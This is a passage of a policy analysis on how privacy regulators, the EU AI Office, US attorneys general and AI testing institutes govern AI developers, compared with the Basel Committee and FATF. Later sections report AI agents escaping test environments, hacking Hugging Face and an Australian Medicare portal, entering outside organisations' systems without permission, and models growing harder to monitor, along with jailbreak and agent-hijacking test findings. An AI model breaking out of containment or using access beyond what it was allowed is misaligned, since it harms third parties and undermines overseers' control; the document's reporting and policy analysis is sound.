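Whether a change spreads seems to depend mainly on whether the company knows whose data it has. A social network knows roughly where each account holder lives, so it can leave out Europeans' posts and keep everyone else's. Text scraped from the web has no reliable label for its author's country, so a developer that wants to mask names has to mask them throughout. Demands about scraped text should therefore spread further than demands about users' own posts. The cases fit this explanation, but there are only a few.

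The ChatGPT setting doesn't fit as well. OpenAI could have limited the setting to Europe but offered it to everyone. This probably had little effect on the company, since very few people used the setting at first.

The assessments X wrote for the GDPR gave it a starting point in Brazil, but it still had to satisfy the Brazilian regulator. They covered X's privacy risks and its legitimate interest in AI training. The regulator required X to adapt them explicitly to Brazilian law, and in December 2024 ordered it to stop training on children's data, PPC Land reported.

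Companies can also respond to strict rules by launching a product late. Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it enough information about privacy risks. Bard reached the EU in July, with clearer information and more controls for users. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could interpret images from European developers, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple also delayed its AI features in the EU until spring 2025, but it blamed competition law, so late launches can't all be attributed to privacy regulators.

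Bradford's theory assumes that companies would lose too much business by staying out of Europe. That is probably true of Google as a whole, but it would lose little by keeping one new chatbot out for two months. A delay also gives the company time to prepare a European version instead of changing the one it offers everywhere else.

### What six American developers do with people's chats

The best measurement of the industry's privacy practices is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford University study by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025). It covers the consumer chatbots of six American developers, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents, including privacy policies, more specific sub-policies and help pages, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They coded these by hand, using categories based mainly on California's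 privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

They concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default:

| Company | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Apparently | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
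| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence on Amazon is weaker than the rest because its written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot. The paper is also inconsistent about Google, which offers no clear way to opt out according to the text but does according to the summary table. Even the companies that delete most chats appeared to keep some indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

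Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google's policy limited this to teenagers who opted in, while Amazon, Meta and OpenAI described no special treatment for users aged 13 to 17. Only Microsoft specifically said that it removed details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

Until September 2025, Anthropic, unlike the other companies, trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. That August, it announced that it would train on chats unless the user opted out. Under the new policy, it keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and thirty days if not.

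More than two years after Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the developer with the most protective default adopted the same default as its competitors, which is the opposite of what regulators hoped for. King and colleagues describe strong commercial pressure to do so. Developers say they have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can, and more websites now block their crawlers, so their own users' conversations have become more valuable. OpenAI still had the same default in September 2026.

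No European ruling required Anthropic to keep its stricter policy. Quebec's law, as its regulator interprets it, probably would have, because it requires privacy settings to default to the most protective level. But Quebec, with about nine million people, is too small to meet Bradford's condition on market size, and none of the six companies seems to have adopted Quebec's rule worldwide.

AI companies usually exclude business customers' chats from training unless the customer agrees, and they can evidently build good models without that data. Businesses negotiate contracts and can refuse to buy a chatbot that learns from their confidential information, so commercial bargaining has probably done more than privacy regulators to make this exclusion the default.

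The Stanford study is a limited test of whether regulation spreads. It covered American companies at one point in time, although it added Anthropic's later change before publication, and it did not compare the companies' American policies with their European ones. It also measured what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. For example, OpenAI has told Canadian regulators that it masks personal details in chats before training, but the researchers found that commitment only in Microsoft's documents. A better study would repeat the coding every year and compare the settings that new users see in several countries.

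King and colleagues also warned that AI agents would blur the boundaries between products by drawing on people's emails and documents. Several companies have since promised the Irish commission not to train on private messages that their agents could reach, which addresses part of that problem. These promises are the best evidence so far that a regulator has changed several developers' plans at once, although they may apply only in Europe.

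### Whether regulators' rules are converging

Even if companies keep separate versions of their products, regulators could agree on what those products must do. In a 2026 paper in *International Data Privacy Law*, Wenlong Li of Zhejiang University and three colleagues examined this by comparing 19 sets of guidance on AI training, published between 2020 and 2024, with what authorities demanded in actual cases.

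All 19 sets of guidance accepted that legitimate interest is a relevant legal basis for training, according to PPC Land's account of the paper. The authorities agreed less about what a company must do to rely on it:

- **Opting out:** most authorities wanted people to be able to refuse. Even so, the European Data Protection Board implied that this was essential, while Spain's regulator treated it as good practice.
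- **Consent and expectations:** authorities agreed only partly. Guidance from Singapore and from ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian countries, gave priority to consent but recognised legitimate interest in practice. Australia insisted on explicit consent for sensitive data, including some photographs and recordings.
- **Scraping and the amount of data:** authorities disagreed most here. Britain's regulator first accepted that alternatives to scraping were impractical, then said that developers must justify their choice. Most guidance told companies to use only the data they needed, but regulators rarely punished them for collecting too much.

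Regulators agree most on opt-outs, the measure that burdens developers least. If most people never opt out, nearly all the data stays in place, whereas a strict limit on scraping could force a company to train differently. Li and colleagues warn that legitimate interest could become "little more than a formality".

The *Submission to the European Data Protection Board's Public Consultation* criticized the variety of national interpretations and called the guidance a "patchwork". It asked the Board to write a section specifically about AI training, with practical steps and regular audits.

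The Board has since published guidelines on web scraping. According to the law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the Board now considers that consent will probably be unavailable for data that developers collect indirectly and on a large scale. This clarifies the Board's position but also brings it closer to what developers were already doing.

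The guidelines also make a developer that obtains an already scraped dataset responsible for its own use of the data. In November 2024, Italy's Garante had already criticised GEDI, a media group that supplied content to OpenAI, for its risk assessment and handling of sensitive data. Duties like these can apply to companies that never train a model, and could make publishers more careful about what they license.

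Regulators and governments in several countries took similar action against DeepSeek. Berlin's privacy commissioner declared its service unlawful in June 2025 and asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Canada and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to concern about data going to China, so these actions don't show that the same authorities would agree on how to treat an American developer.

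Laws on AI itself have converged even less, and other countries have so far copied the EU's privacy law much more than its AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own on general-purpose AI. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the 85 binding provisions in the sample. The other jurisdictions had often created similar institutions and types of guidance, but not similar duties for the companies that build the models.

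### How the EU may change its own law

The EU may now loosen the privacy rules that others copied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, which would amend several technology laws. The original proposal contained two important changes for AI training, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

Under the first change, pseudonymised data (in which a code or other substitute replaces details such as names) would no longer count as personal for a company that had no means of working out whom it described. The company could then train on it without following the GDPR. The second change would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI systems, subject to certain conditions.

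On 21 October 2026, the EU's national governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the narrower definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had opposed that definition in a joint opinion. A network of regulators may therefore have helped to preserve the law it enforces, though the governments also had their own objections.

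The governments kept the provision on legitimate interest, now Article 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it lets companies develop and operate AI using personal data on that basis, without consent. The governments' text also adds provisions that allow the use of sensitive data in AI training with safeguards.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate a final text with EU governments and the Commission, and it expects to do so in February 2027. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

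Reports differ on whether Germany supported the governments' text. noyb says it did, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* says that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both could be partly right, because the package also covers cookies, and Germany had several objections to that part. In 2025, Germany had asked for even broader exemptions for AI training, so if it did vote against the package, it probably wasn't seeking stricter rules on training.

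The EU has already adopted the part of the omnibus that amends the AI Act, its main law on AI. That part postponed several deadlines for companies but also included the ban on apps that undress people, as the title of the European Parliament's announcement, *AI Act* (2026), shows. Lawmakers were therefore willing to add a strict rule against a specific harm while loosening more general rules.

### Is the law following the developers?

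Companies began training on personal data without consent before regulators had agreed that they could. In December 2024 the Board accepted the practice under some conditions, and Article 88bis would now write it into the GDPR. KIberblick points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so Article 88bis would confirm a practice whose legality is disputed. This is almost the reverse of the Brussels effect, because the European rule may follow the companies' global practice.

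Developers aren't the only influence on lawmakers. Bieker and Nolan (2026), in *European AI FOMO*, argue that the Commission is retreating from its role as a global rule setter because it fears missing out on AI. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, from the American think tank CEPA, describes pressure from Washington. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to their digital rules. The EU's large market should give it power over American companies, but the American government can also use access to its own market to put pressure on the EU.

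noyb calls Article 88bis a "digital expropriation". It argues that the article would cover old posts and chats, including those of people who have never been customers of an AI company. The governments did add references to the right to object and to companies' duty to organise their compliance properly, but noyb says both would apply anyway. It also expects large American companies to benefit most, because they hold the most data.

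Whether noyb is right depends mainly on how Article 88bis affects the three-step test for legitimate interest. If the article only confirms that AI training can be a legitimate interest, the law would barely change, because the Board has already accepted this. If it presumes that the company's interest outweighs people's rights, as noyb reads it, regulators would lose the third step, which they use to demand safeguards. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's analysis of the Commission's proposal, took a milder view of that earlier version and said that companies would still have to show necessity, limit the data and be open about its use.

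### Whether clearer rules would help regulators

Arguably, a more permissive law could still be easier to enforce. The Garante, the ChatGPT taskforce and Ireland's regulator have spent years on whether companies may train on personal data without consent, and no final decision on OpenAI has answered the question. If the law allowed it, regulators could go straight to checking whether a company told people about the training, honoured their objections and filtered the data. Failures to do these things are easier to prove than a failure to balance a commercial interest against everyone's rights.

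Clearer rules would also make it harder for companies to benefit from disagreements between regulators. *AI at risk in the EU* attributes much of Europe's legal uncertainty to fragmented enforcement. It says startups are hurt most because they can't afford to deal with many interpretations. It calls for a stronger role for the European Data Protection Board, but notes that each national authority still had to interpret the Board's opinion on AI models for itself.

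A clear permission doesn't produce clear duties, which weakens this argument. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, agrees that businesses need rules they can understand and enforcement they can predict, but thinks most of the Commission's proposals on data would undermine the package's own aims. Article 88bis would settle whether companies need consent, but regulators would still have to argue about what counts as a sufficient safeguard. Li and colleagues found the least agreement on that question.

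Parliament could fix this by writing specific safeguards into the article. It could set a minimum notice period before training begins, require an objection form that non-users can also use, and make developers filter out personal details and publish the error rate. Meta and OpenAI have already adopted versions of most of these measures, so other large developers would find it hard to argue that the measures are impossible.

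## Existing networks for frontier AI safety and models from finance

Frontier models that can find software flaws and models that break out of their developers' test environments became practical problems in 2026, and privacy law barely covers either. The EU's AI Office, the attorneys general of American states and an international network of government institutes already deal with some of these risks, but their powers over companies differ greatly. Financial regulators faced a similar mismatch between global firms and national powers decades earlier. Two of their informal networks, the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force, now influence the law in most countries.

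### The network of testing institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through a technical institute that tests AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

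A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety", which Britain and the United States had already dropped from their own institutes' names. The new name fits the network's work fairly well, because its members compare ways of testing models and don't decide which are safe enough to release.

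The United States is open about its aims in the network. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the emerging consensus on testing reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". Verdier would expect any national regulator to advocate for its own country's interests.

Members ran three joint testing exercises in the network's first year:

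- In November 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score.
- In early 2025, they tried harmful requests in ten languages on two other downloadable models. The safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and they worked worst against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.
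- In July 2025, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The organisers cared more about learning how to run such tests than about how any model scored.

The exercises improved the institutes' methods, but there is no public sign that a company changed a model because of them.

In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced after a meeting in Seoul. The guide, written for independent testers, covers how to choose tests that fit the question, keep settings and scoring comparable, and record results. It also covers capability elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. A tester who gives a model too little time or the wrong tools will underestimate what it can do.

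In a separate publication, France's institute advised testers with limited time and money to first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. The network has no such decision to make, because it has not agreed on a level of capability at which a developer should stop or add safeguards, and it could not enforce one.

Institutes get access to unreleased models mainly because companies agree to provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Later that year, the British and American institutes tested models from both companies before their release.

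Voluntary access has led to at least one clear change in practice. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, much faster than it responded to any privacy regulator. But the repair took little effort, and OpenAI needed its product to be secure. If an institute wanted to delay a profitable model for six months, the company would have no similar reason to agree and could stop cooperating.

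### What the EU AI Office can compel

The EU belongs to the network too, and its AI Office has much stronger powers than the typical testing institute. The Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These rules took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Its power to compel them started on 2 August 2026.

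The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, keep these models secure and report serious incidents. Several developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this.

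WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Office's main powers:

1. It can request information and documents.
2. It can obtain access to a model and evaluate it.
3. It can require the company to correct a problem or reduce a risk.
4. In serious cases, it can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A company that refuses one of these requests can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

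The AI Act also avoids one problem that weakened privacy enforcement. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer can't change its regulator by opening an office in Dublin.

The European Commission has said that "technical compliance dialogues", the Office's talks with companies, remain its first choice for checking compliance. But the Office used its formal powers quickly. On 24 August it sent developers its first requests for information, with extra questions about models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

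They came soon after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations without permission. Both developers voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

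In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

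On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. The Office does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered a company to withdraw a model.

The incidents may be a bad first case for the Office, because they happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this puts the tests outside the Act. But the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if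 everything before release were exempt. The Office has a reasonable argument, but a court may have to decide.

The Office is also small for its task. In spring 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They called on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about computing power and test results.

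### American attorneys general

The AI Office's harshest measure is to keep a model out of Europe, whereas American authorities can act directly against the company's headquarters, staff and bank accounts. State attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers, can demand documents from companies and sue them under state consumer-protection law. They often work together informally, as privacy regulators do, but each can go to court in their own state.

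In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities, according to *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Florida sued the company the same month. In August, 15 states led by Iowa began asking about the Hugging Face break-in.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, explains that they avoided a joint settlement because they want local juries to hear the cases. The lawsuits rely on much of the same evidence, including chat logs and whistleblower accounts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and allowing harm to children.

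Arizona's complaint against OpenAI shows how broadly consumer law might apply to AI. It accuses the company of making false statements about safety and human oversight, designing the product to make users dependent, and giving unreliable medical and legal advice. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting hacks from consumers.

This last claim gives the states a way around the problem the EU faces. Arizona doesn't need a law governing AI testing if it can prove that OpenAI misled customers about its testing. But it may be hard to persuade a jury that people chose ChatGPT because they trusted OpenAI's test environments. The claims about children are easier to understand and may do better.

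The states are asking for civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds certain safeguards. Such an injunction would restrain a frontier developer more than anything privacy regulators have obtained, but the cases are less than two months old and no court has granted one.

Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued are Republicans, like the president, who wants America to lead in AI. Verdier's theory would suggest that American officials go easy on American companies, but these officials answer to voters in their own states, who may care more about their children than about the national AI industry.

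The best example of what attorneys general can achieve is from 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to object. In return for not objecting, they obtained commitments, including that a safety committee of the non-profit parent could halt the release of a model. The committee belongs to OpenAI, so this is not independent oversight, but the testing institutes have no power to demand such a concession.

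Federal authorities can go further. On the day of the eight lawsuits, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. In June, a US export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. No foreign regulator has taken comparable action against a frontier model.

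### How Basel standards became law

The central bank governors of ten leading economies created the Basel Committee in late 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with losses. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, now from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, the committee's decisions have no legal force.

Its first major standard, in 1988, dealt with capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks with little capital can lend more cheaply, so each country worried that strict rules would put its own banks at a disadvantage. The committee agreed on a common minimum:

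capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Each asset counted according to its risk. A loan to an ordinary company counted in full, a home mortgage at half, and cash not at all. A bank therefore needed €8 million of capital for €100 million of company loans, and €4 million for the same amount of mortgages.

Members then wrote the standard into their own binding rules. The EU adopted a directive, while American regulators used powers they already had over their banks. Almost every country with international banks eventually followed, including many that had no seat on the committee.

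Countries outside the Basel Committee had good reasons to adopt its standards. An earlier deal between the United States and Britain had raised the prospect that the two would apply their own standard to foreign banks in New York and London. Since 1991, American law has also required regulators to consider how well a foreign bank's home country supervises it before letting it open an American office. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the committee's principles when they assess a country's financial system.

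The committee added a serious form of peer review only in 2012, after the financial crisis. Supervisors from other countries compare a member's rules with the standard, line by line, and publish one of four grades from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Many members corrected their rules during the review.

Peer review worked less well on a member that did not want to change. In December 2014, reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted banks from holding capital against certain risks in their derivatives trades with companies. Publicity did not overcome the interests of European banks and their customers, and the EU kept the exemption when it revised its law ten years later.

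### Criticism of the Basel Committee

The most damaging criticism is that many banks met the standards and failed anyway. Basel II, the 2004 version, let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans if a supervisor approved. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, received approval in June 2007. Its capital requirement fell, so it announced a higher dividend. In September its customers queued to withdraw their money, in the first run on a British bank in well over a century. The bank had relied on short-term borrowing that was no longer available, a risk the capital ratio did not measure.

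Banks' own models were also inconsistent. In 2013 the committee gave many banks the same imaginary portfolio of loans and found that differences in their models alone could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%. It later set a floor, so a bank's own model can't reduce its total requirement below 72.5% of the result from a standard formula. AI developers also run most of the tests on their own models, and nobody has set a comparable floor for them.

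*Rethinking Bank Regulation* (2006), by James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine, compared bank rules in more than 150 countries and found little evidence that stricter capital rules or more powerful supervisors made banking systems more stable. Rules that required banks to disclose accurate information had better results. A comparison between countries can't fully separate the effects of regulation from other differences between them, but the findings are a reason not to treat widespread adoption of a rule as proof that it works.

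Other critics object to how the committee reached its standards. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians used the first accord to impose costs on foreign banks, particularly Japanese ones. Until 2009 most developing countries had no seat on the committee, though many adopted its rules. The standards are also slow to take effect. The committee finished its response to the 2008 crisis in 2017, and American regulators did not propose rules for the final part until 2023. A year later, after a fierce campaign by banks, the regulators announced that they would rewrite the proposed rules.

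### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts more pressure on countries outside it. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it added terrorist financing in 2001. Its standards are 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. FATF has 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised through regional bodies to follow its standards.

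The FATF can't fine a country or order it to pass a law. It works through publicity:

1. Experts from other countries check whether a country has adopted the recommendations and whether its system works in practice.
2. A country with poor results usually gets a year to improve.
3. If it doesn't improve enough, its government agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF adds the country to its public "grey list".
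4. The FATF reviews progress several times a year. When the country has completed the plan, inspectors visit, and the FATF removes it from the list.
5. The most serious cases go on the "black list", which in 2025 consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. The FATF asks all countries to apply tougher checks to them, and in the worst cases countermeasures.

Most of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks. The FATF does not ask for automatic extra checks on these countries, but banks in New York or Frankfurt fear fines from their own regulators if dirty money passes through them. They may ask a customer in a listed country for more documents, charge more, or close the account. Local businesses then complain to their government, which can end these problems by completing its FATF action plan.

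### How much listing costs a country

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that money flowing into a country from abroad fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the country was put on the grey list. They compared emerging and developing countries before and after listing, and used machine learning to choose which other economic factors to control for.

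That effect is very large, probably too large to rely on for any particular country. Governments often have other problems around the time the FATF lists them, and no statistical method can account for all of them.

Payment records are a more direct measure. In a 2016 paper for the Center for Global Development, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used data from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. They found that the number of payments listed countries received from abroad fell by up to 10%, but the number they sent did not change.

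A 2017 study by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, however, found no general effect of listing on cross-border bank flows. The United Arab Emirates attracted record foreign investment while it was on the grey list from 2022 to 2024. Listing may hurt rich financial centres less because investors want to be there anyway.

The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries. The effect was greatest in countries closely tied to international markets, as one would expect if banks were applying the pressure.

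### Criticism of the Financial Action Task Force

New laws have had much less effect on crime. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the global system stops less than 0.1% of criminal money, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. His figures depend on very rough guesses about the size of the criminal economy. But the FATF's own 2022 report also found that many countries still struggled to use its standards effectively, although countries had adopted 76% of them, up from 36% a decade earlier. Privacy regulators found a similar gap between companies' policies and their practices.

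The lists also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Some banks avoid the expense of extra checks by dropping whole groups of customers, including migrants who send money home and charities in war zones. Several governments have used the recommendations as an excuse to restrict charities that criticize them, and the FATF rewrote its guidance on charities in 2023 to discourage this.

Powerful countries seem to have less to fear from the FATF's grey list. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible grade for failing to record who really owned companies, but never listed it. One bad grade is not enough for a listing, and the FATF has listed members such as Turkey and South Africa. Still, even if the FATF listed the United States, banks would find it hard to avoid the country because so much international business uses dollars.

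### Which of these strengths the AI bodies have

The finance networks gained weight because their members could make binding rules at home, agreed on standards that reviewers could check, and let other members inspect their work. Countries also paid a price for staying outside. The AI bodies have some of these features, but none has all of them:

| Feature | Basel Committee | FATF | Testing institutes | EU AI Office | US state attorneys general |
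| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding powers at home | Yes | Yes | The EU has them, but most institutes do not | Yes | Yes, through the courts |
| Agreed standards | Yes, including numerical limits | Yes, 40 recommendations | Only for testing methods | Yes, the AI Act and a code of practice | No, each applies state law |
| Peer review of members | Yes, since 2012 | Yes | No, they jointly test models instead | No, it is a single authority | No |
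| Penalty for staying outside | Harder access to major financial markets | Costlier payments and possibly less investment | None | A company can lose the EU market | A company based in the US can't easily stay outside |

The penalties in finance fall on countries. A government that supervises its banks badly makes business harder for all of its banks and exporters. The AI bodies can penalise only companies, so a government that hosts a frontier developer and doesn't supervise it faces no comparable penalty.

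Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which might borrow more from finance. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international bodies. In April 2026 it gathered information from its members about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Claims Journal (2026). Its current chair, Andrew Bailey, publicly warned about the risks of frontier AI in August (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026).

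## Whether the privacy record carries over to frontier AI safety

Privacy regulators lack most of what made the finance networks effective, but they still got results from foreign AI companies, which is the main argument for copying them. They were able to act under existing laws. Italy restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 under a regulation that had applied since 2018, while the EU AI Office could not compel a developer to do anything until August 2026. Privacy regulators also uncovered practices that companies had not made public. South Korea's regulator discovered that DeepSeek was sending users' prompts to another company, and DeepSeek stopped.

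A safety network could begin in the same way, using the laws on hacking, consumer protection and faulty products that most countries already have. Australia recently had to find out how much a government can do with such laws, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into one of its websites.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal AI agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

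OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had found a way to make the server follow its instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or other personal information. The model reached four Australian government systems in all, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks misbehaving AI agents.

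| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that another agent broke into Hugging Face |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
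| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach in New York |

Nobody knew about the breach for about eight weeks. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and Services Australia took another 12 days to contact the company. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, said Altman did not mention the breach.

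A network of regulators could have shortened the second and third of these periods. It could have run a staffed contact point for urgent reports, so OpenAI did not have to use a public inbox. It could also have written to every frontier developer after the Hugging Face break-in to ask which other outside systems their models had entered. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because of the review that followed that break-in, so it might have answered in August if given a short deadline. But the network could not have revealed a breach that OpenAI had not yet found, and OpenAI would have had no duty to answer.

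The next step was to gather evidence. Services Australia could examine its own server, and its security staff confirmed the weakness within a few days of reading the email. OpenAI had the rest, including the agent's instructions, the record of what it did, and the results of a search through "billions" of other runs. Members of a network could have compared their server logs to see whether the same agent had visited them. Technical experts in one country could also have helped another interpret OpenAI's records, but they would still have depended on OpenAI to hand them over.

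Australia then made its demands alone, and OpenAI responded quickly. Albanese told Altman that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Five days after Albanese revealed the breach, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such incidents. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

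Kwon told the inquiry that the breach had led OpenAI to add monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The monitoring changes how OpenAI trains its models, which is more than most privacy regulators have achieved. But OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in and questions from the EU AI Office, so it probably had other reasons to add the monitoring.

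Several governments acting together could have asked for more than Australia did, such as one reporting deadline in all their countries, a list of every government system that OpenAI's models had entered, and an independent test of the new monitoring. OpenAI might have agreed to the first two, since it says it wants clearer reporting standards. If it had refused the third, the governments would have had no agreed penalty to impose.

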